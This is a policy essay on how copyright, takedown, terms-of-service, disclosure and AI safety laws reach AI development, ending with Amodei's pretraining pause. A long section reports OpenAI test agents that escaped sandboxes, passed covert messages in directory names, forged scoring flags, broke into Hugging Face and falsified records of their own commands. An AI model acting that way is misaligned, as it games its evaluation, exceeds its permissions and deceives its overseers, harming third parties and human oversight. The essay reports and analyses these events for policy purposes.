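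Blocking has become easier since then. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network carries about a fifth of web traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites. But many crawlers ignore robots.txt, the file a site uses to ask bots to stay away. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge bots, reported that about 13% of AI bots' requests ignored it in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% at the end of 2024. TollBit profits when publishers worry about bots, but *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that bots increasingly ignore opt-outs.

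The restrictions therefore most affect the developers who obey them. A company that copied the web in 2019 still has its copy, while an academic group that starts today usually relies on Common Crawl, a public archive whose crawler many publishers block along with the commercial ones. Cooper and colleagues argue that legal uncertainty favours companies with large legal teams, and they worry that exclusive licences will divert new material to the major laboratories. For now, price seems to exclude more developers than exclusivity does, since News Corp has sold licences to both OpenAI and Meta.

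Small models can perform fairly well without restricted text. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan et al., 2025) compared models of 1.5 billion parameters trained with and without text from sites that had opted out. Obeying the opt-outs barely reduced the models' general knowledge, but leaving out major publishers made them worse at biomedical questions. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes models of 7 billion parameters, trained on openly licensed and public-domain text, that matched older Llama models trained with similar computing power. Frontier models need far more text, so neither result settles whether a frontier developer could do the same.

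Publishers' crawler blocks are a poor substitute for the filtering developers can do to make a model less dangerous, even though both remove biomedical knowledge. Publishers block crawlers to protect their income, so the blocks remove cancer research along with anything hazardous, and they have no effect on a developer that ignores them.

### Bans on training rivals with a model's answers

AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic trained on other people's writing without permission, but their terms bar customers from using a model's answers to build a competing model. The terms are meant to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers to copy some of its abilities cheaply. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to build a chatbot called Alpaca by training a small Meta model on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. They prohibited commercial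 use of Alpaca, partly because of OpenAI's terms.

Distillation has since become a subject of diplomatic dispute. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On September 8 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that the US government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of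 several factors.

The practice is common and not illegal in itself, so an American company's legal complaint rests largely on its terms of service. Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), doubt that courts would enforce those terms. American copyright protects human authorship, so nobody owns most of what a chatbot writes, and a developer has little to license. Without copyright, the terms are only a contract, which binds the customer who accepted it but not a stranger who finds the answers online. Federal copyright law may also override a contract that would create something like copyright where Congress granted none.

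Judge Alsup, who later decided *Bartz*, accepted a version of that last argument in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), when he dismissed X's attempt to use its terms against a company that scraped and sold public posts. When Lemley and Henderson wrote, no developer had sued to enforce its terms against misuse of a model. Developers suspended accounts instead. Winning such a case could also hurt OpenAI or Anthropic. If a developer's terms can stop a rival from training on its chatbot's answers, a newspaper's terms can presumably stop OpenAI from training on its articles. Terms of service already restrict nearly half of C4.

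### Takedown notices over leaked code and weights

AI companies have a stronger claim when someone copies their software. Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 law that also contains Section 1201, lets a copyright owner send a website a notice demanding that it remove infringing material. A site that complies promptly avoids liability for hosting the material, so sites usually remove it before checking whether the claim is valid. The person who posted it can object, and the site may then restore it unless the owner sues.

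In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent. Users copied it to the code-sharing site GitHub, and Anthropic sent GitHub a takedown notice. TechCrunch reported that GitHub removed about 8,100 repositories, including legitimate copies of code that Anthropic had chosen to publish. Anthropic said this was a mistake and withdrew the notice for all but one repository and 96 copies of it.

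Anthropic's rights in the code may be narrower than the takedown notice implied. Its staff have said that Claude writes much of Claude Code, and the Copyright Office holds that purely AI-generated material gets no copyright protection. Nobody tested this point, because a takedown notice does not need a judge's approval.

Meta used the same procedure in March 2023, after the weights of its first Llama model leaked. It had GitHub remove a program that downloaded the weights, but file-sharing networks kept distributing them. Four months later, Meta released the next version for almost anyone to download. In March, it was evidently more concerned about losing control over who had the model than about the danger of strangers having it.

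### Where safety and market position coincide

Licence fees have no particular connection to safety. A publisher charges the same for an article however dangerous the buyer's model is and whatever tests and safeguards the buyer has. Fees might slow some developers, but they would slow the poorest first, and those are rarely at the frontier.

Enforcing limits on distillation, for example by detecting thousands of fake accounts, serves public safety as well as Anthropic's sales. Anthropic argues that illicit copies of its models are unlikely to keep the safeguards. This is plausible, because the filters around a model do not pass to a copy, and a copier can choose which answers to train on. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers also publish their weights, so users can remove any safeguards that remain.

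A takedown notice against stolen frontier weights would serve both purposes for the same reason, if it arrived before the weights had spread. Security that prevents the theft matters far more, because the notice's legal basis is uncertain (Lemley and Henderson doubt that copyright protects weights at all) and a thief planning an attack would not keep the weights on GitHub.

The terms of service go beyond safety. They forbid even a careful competitor to train on a model's answers, and they make no exception for an academic who wants to build a small model to study. Lemley and Henderson think that courts should be least willing to enforce the bans on competition and that legislatures should decide which uses of AI are harmful. Until legislatures do, OpenAI and Anthropic write the rules on copying their models and decide which customers' accounts to close.

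## Which dangers these laws reach and which they miss

Copyright and Section 1201 apply mainly while a developer collects data, and consumer and nuisance law apply mainly after someone has been harmed. In between, the developer trains its model to solve hard problems, tests it and uses it internally. In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents at this stage, and they broke into another company's servers.

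### From the first data to open weights

The table follows the stages of a model's development. Disclosure law here means the European and Californian requirements for training-data summaries and the rules on what companies tell investors. Consumer law here includes public nuisance.

| Stage | Copyright | Section 1201 | Disclosure law | Consumer law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web data | Applies, subject to fair use | Applies if the developer bypassed a lock | Public summary | Applies if the developer misled people about their data |
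| Licensed data | The licence settles it | Does not apply if the owner supplied the files | Public summary, with less detail | Rarely applies |
| Synthetic data | Applies if the text repeats a protected work | Rarely applies | The developer must mention it | Rarely applies |
| Reinforcement learning | Rarely applies | Rarely applies | Almost nothing | Applies after harm |
| Internal use | Applies only to earlier copying | Applies only to earlier scraping | Investors in listed companies | Applies after harm to outsiders or a false promise |
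| Theft of weights | Takedown notices, if copyright protects weights | Might apply to the thief | Investors in listed companies | Applies if the developer lied about its security |
| Release | Applies to infringing answers | Rarely applies | Summary due by release | Applies to deception and harm |
| Open weights | Applies to the developer, but cannot recall copies | Rarely applies | Summary, but often no technical file | Applies to the developer, but cannot recall copies |
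| Foreign developer | Depends on where the copying happened | Depends on where the circumvention happened | Applies if it offers the model in the EU or California | Applies in theory, but is hard to enforce |

Someone who steals a model's weights breaks computer-crime and trade-secret law, but those laws punish the thief and do not require the developer to protect the weights. A listed company such as Anthropic must tell investors about a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that the attack is material. That notice might come too late to stop the thief from running the model, and private companies do not have to give one.

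### How much progress still depends on copyrighted text

These laws apply most strongly to pretraining, so their importance depends on how much of a model's ability comes from that stage. Sam Altman called it "impossible" to create useful AI models without copyrighted material, according to Plagiarism Today's *Why Copyright Won't Kill AI* (2024), although Adobe and Nvidia had by then launched systems trained on licensed content.

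Soon afterwards, two developers relied on training material that no outside owner controls. Text written by other models made up about 40% of the pretraining data for Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which it improved through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This training used no worked solutions by people, and the model's score on an American high-school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

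Both companies still relied partly on other people's writing. R1-Zero started as a base model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the OpenAI model that wrote much of Phi-4's synthetic text had itself learned from the web. Both results are also old for this field. Outsiders cannot calculate how much of a current model's ability comes from each stage of training, because frontier developers do not publish this. Still, an order against copying more books would hurt a company without a base model far more than one that can keep improving a good base model on problems written by its own staff or software.

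### Four test cases

A developer could pay for every document, get each file from its owner, and still end up with a model that can help someone design a biological weapon. Copyright owners would have no claim, and nobody would have bypassed a digital lock. The developer's public summaries could be complete and accurate without mentioning virology. Paying might even make the model more dangerous, since in experiments, small models trained without major publishers' material did worse on biomedical questions. Consumer law offers a little more, because an attorney general could sue for deception before any attack if the developer had advertised safeguards that did not work. Without a false promise, the state would probably have to rely on nuisance law and show that an attack was likely.

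Suppose a start-up downloads 10,000 novels from a pirate site and trains a small model that suggests names for characters. Nobody could do any damage with the model, but if the owners registered the novels in time and won in court, statutory damages would run from $7.5 million to $1.5 billion. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement covered about 48 times as many books. A judge who followed Alsup would probably find the start-up liable for the pirated copies, while one who followed Chhabria might accept fair use. California's AB 2013 would also require a summary of the data, because it has no exemption for small companies. Section 1201 would apply only if the start-up had removed the books' digital locks itself, and consumer law only if it had lied, for instance about where the books came from. This outcome is ordinary for copyright law, but it is overreach as a safety measure, because the penalty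 could cripple a company whose model is harmless.

These laws are much harder to apply to a dangerous model that its developer keeps in-house. Suppose a company uses such a model to speed up its own research, and the model can also find and exploit software flaws. The company owes no European or Californian summary until it offers the model to the public. Copyright owners could sue over the training data, but only if they learned that the model existed. A listed company must tell investors about important risks, which is how the public learned that Anthropic had reached its safety threshold. The model has no customers for consumer law to protect, so an attorney general would have to show that an outsider was injured, that the company made a false promise, or that the danger was serious enough to count as a nuisance.

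An open-weight model released abroad can't be withdrawn once people have downloaded it. If a Chinese company copied American books in China, American copyright law would not ordinarily cover the copying. An owner could try to show that the published weights contain her book, as GEMA did in Munich with its lyrics, but she might never collect damages. Section 1201 has the same territorial limit. The EU requires a summary of training data wherever the developer is based, but the Dublin auditors found one from only one Chinese developer. Regulators could more easily act against a local company that builds a service on the model, but the downloaded copies would keep working.

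Such a model can also help defenders. The Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face had to analyse the July attack with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, because the safety guardrails on the American models it tried first got in the way.

### The Hugging Face break-in

To test how well its models could hack, OpenAI turned off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks and put its agents in *sandboxes*, isolated computing environments that were supposed to have no internet access. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to attack a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proved the attack had worked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because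 the flaw could not be exploited.

On July 8 OpenAI began runs that launched tens of thousands of agents. Some, mostly those with impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in the internal service they used to install software, and began leaving messages there in directory names. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

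Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They wrongly believed that the scoring software would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not earned. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on July 11, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. One agent found credentials for the site and uploaded a dataset that made the site's server return unrelated files (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hundreds of others copied the method.

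Agents also learned to falsify the record of their own commands. METR found successful falsification, all of it small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. After an internal alert on July 19, OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents on July 20 and told the public on July 21. Forlini reports that the activity behind the attack began in May, and OpenAI found that unintended communication between agents rose sharply as training progressed. The danger therefore grew during training, when copyright and disclosure law do almost nothing.

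None of the older laws gave outsiders the right to inspect the test beforehand or to be told about the attack while it was happening, but several could apply afterwards. The scoring code that the agents wanted was presumably copyrighted, so its owner might sue for circumvention. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports more than 17,000 automated actions in the attack. Even if a court counted each one as a separate violation, which is very unlikely, statutory damages would reach only about $42.5 million.

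Criminal law is also hard to apply. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and OpenAI's staff had not intended their agents to do so. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably violate the Act. Consumer and nuisance law proved more usable, though California sued only in November, almost four months after OpenAI's announcement.

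Most of what outsiders know about the agents' reasoning comes from an investigation that no law required. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, excluded its own response from the investigation and could redact anything that was not public. There was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, which they described as often unreliable. They also admitted weighing the risk that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but stood by their conclusions.

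### Why California's safety law did not require a report

California passed SB 53 partly to learn about dangerous incidents at AI companies. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told state lawmakers on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

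The law recognises four kinds of incident. Loss of control over a model and theft of its weights count only if they cause death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, where a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The break-in could have qualified only under the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

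Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded in July that the break-in arguably fell short of the threshold for mandatory reporting. The test was meant to measure hacking, so the exemption for tests probably did not apply. Public reports had not yet shown whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest requirement to meet was a higher catastrophic risk.

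METR's report, published 16 days after Snow's testimony, strengthens the argument that the agents were deceptive, because it documents them falsifying their own records. But they were trying to fool a scorer, not OpenAI's safety monitors, so the state could still reject that argument. The deeper problem, as Arnold and Llerena point out, is that reports are meant to prompt investigations, but a developer needs the results of an investigation to know whether the law requires a report.

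A report would have had to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. No one has to make the report public.

SB 53 does cover internal use in another way, by requiring the largest developers to send the emergency office (Cal OES) confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also publish a framework for managing such risks, but according to a California Assembly analysis, the bill does not prescribe particular standards. It requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage the risks, so a developer that does little can comply by disclosing that.

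Enforcement is hard to observe. Only the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI denied the accusation, and the attorney general's office would not tell Fortune (2026) whether it was investigating. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

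Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. It would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. An auditor might well have found the weak monitoring, but probably could not have caught an attack that lasted a few days. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

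### The other safety laws and bills

| Law or bill | Status | What it requires | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | Test for dangers, reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Unclear reach over purely internal models |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, in force from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Same narrow definition of an incident as California's |
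| FRONTIER Act, US House | In committee | Published framework, outside assessment of the largest developers, emergency federal orders | Emergency orders need an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Duty of care, federal power to block unsafe models | Not yet law, and would override state AI laws |

The European duties go furthest of those in force. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed that threshold. The developer must also protect the model's weights against theft, which SB 53 leaves to the company's own framework. The voluntary code of practice gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

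The EU AI Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. But an introductory note says that models with systemic risk should always meet their obligations, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only for its own research. The Commission's power to fine developers of models with systemic risk began twelve days after OpenAI's announcement.

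Two days after that announcement, six representatives from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Developers' frameworks would have to cover the security of weights and decisions about internal use, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The bill gives officials 180 days to write the main rules, so the rules would have been some months away even if it had passed immediately.

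For the largest companies, licensed private assessors would check whether the framework is adequate. According to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill counts risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", so it can apply before a model is released. The Hugging Face attack might still not have justified a suspension, because it injured nobody.

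The FRONTIER Act would override new state rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but preserve state consumer protection laws. If Congress passed it in that form, California could lose the power to improve the reporting rule that failed in July, though its attorney general could still sue OpenAI afterwards. Stan reported that the Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but would let the government block unsafe models.

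### Whether friction buys time

Some campaigners who fear advanced AI want to fund artists' and authors' lawsuits, even though the plaintiffs have other aims. They argue that new laws may take years, while companies must already obey existing ones. They compare the strategy to that of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that fought American coal plants by suing over any violations it could find. The resulting delays and costs kept plants from being built. Companies also can't weaken a lawsuit by lobbying, as they can a safety bill, so they have to try to win in court.

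The comparison fails in one important respect, because a coal company that loses one site still needs permits for the next, whereas an AI company that loses one collection of books can buy copies, pay for a licence or use other data. Losing a lawsuit also hurts the campaigners, and American judges have so far given the developers of general-purpose chatbots two rulings in favour of training. Some people who share the campaigners' fears worry that weak lawsuits would alienate AI company employees who might otherwise press for caution.

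Supporters of the industry agree with the campaigners that copyright could do serious damage. A Lawfare article calls the suits an "existential threat" to American laboratories and warns that the country's lead over China is fragile. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, argues that Chinese companies worry less about access to data and that Japan and Israel have friendlier rules on data mining. But Justin Hughes, a copyright scholar at Loyola Law School, predicted in BNN Bloomberg's *AI Firms Face Growing List of Lawsuits* that copyright "will neither wound nor kill generative AI".

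Events so far support Hughes's view. Anthropic once argued that even a trial in the *Bartz* case could cause it "irreparable injury", according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s piracy could make its copyright battle existential*, but the company settled and kept building models.

A delay to one company also does less than its length suggests. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

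Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a much smaller figure from his AI forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. In the group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The figure allows a rough estimate of what a copyright order might achieve. OpenAI told the Munich court that retraining a model would take six months. If the effect grew in proportion to the length of the delay, a six-month delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by about nine to thirteen days. The calculation is crude, because a long enough delay would eventually leave researchers without better models to work with, and an order that also stopped a company from using its current models would have a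 larger effect. But it suggests that even a victory for copyright owners might not delay dangerous capabilities by much if it affected only pretraining at one company.

Even an order against every American laboratory would have a limited effect. If they all stopped for 18 months while Chinese laboratories kept their pace, the Chinese laboratories would catch up in 6 to 12 months, and the world would gain at most that much time. The gain might be somewhat larger in practice, because Chinese developers learn partly by distilling American models. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which he considers unlikely without an international agreement.

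In his group's model, how soon a company may use a new AI model for its own research matters more. Amodei has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later ones more capable. If Anthropic did this throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later in the model, and that of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which in the model would delay them by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. A judge in a copyright case would have no reason to order such a wait, because it would not reduce how much of anyone's work a developer copies.
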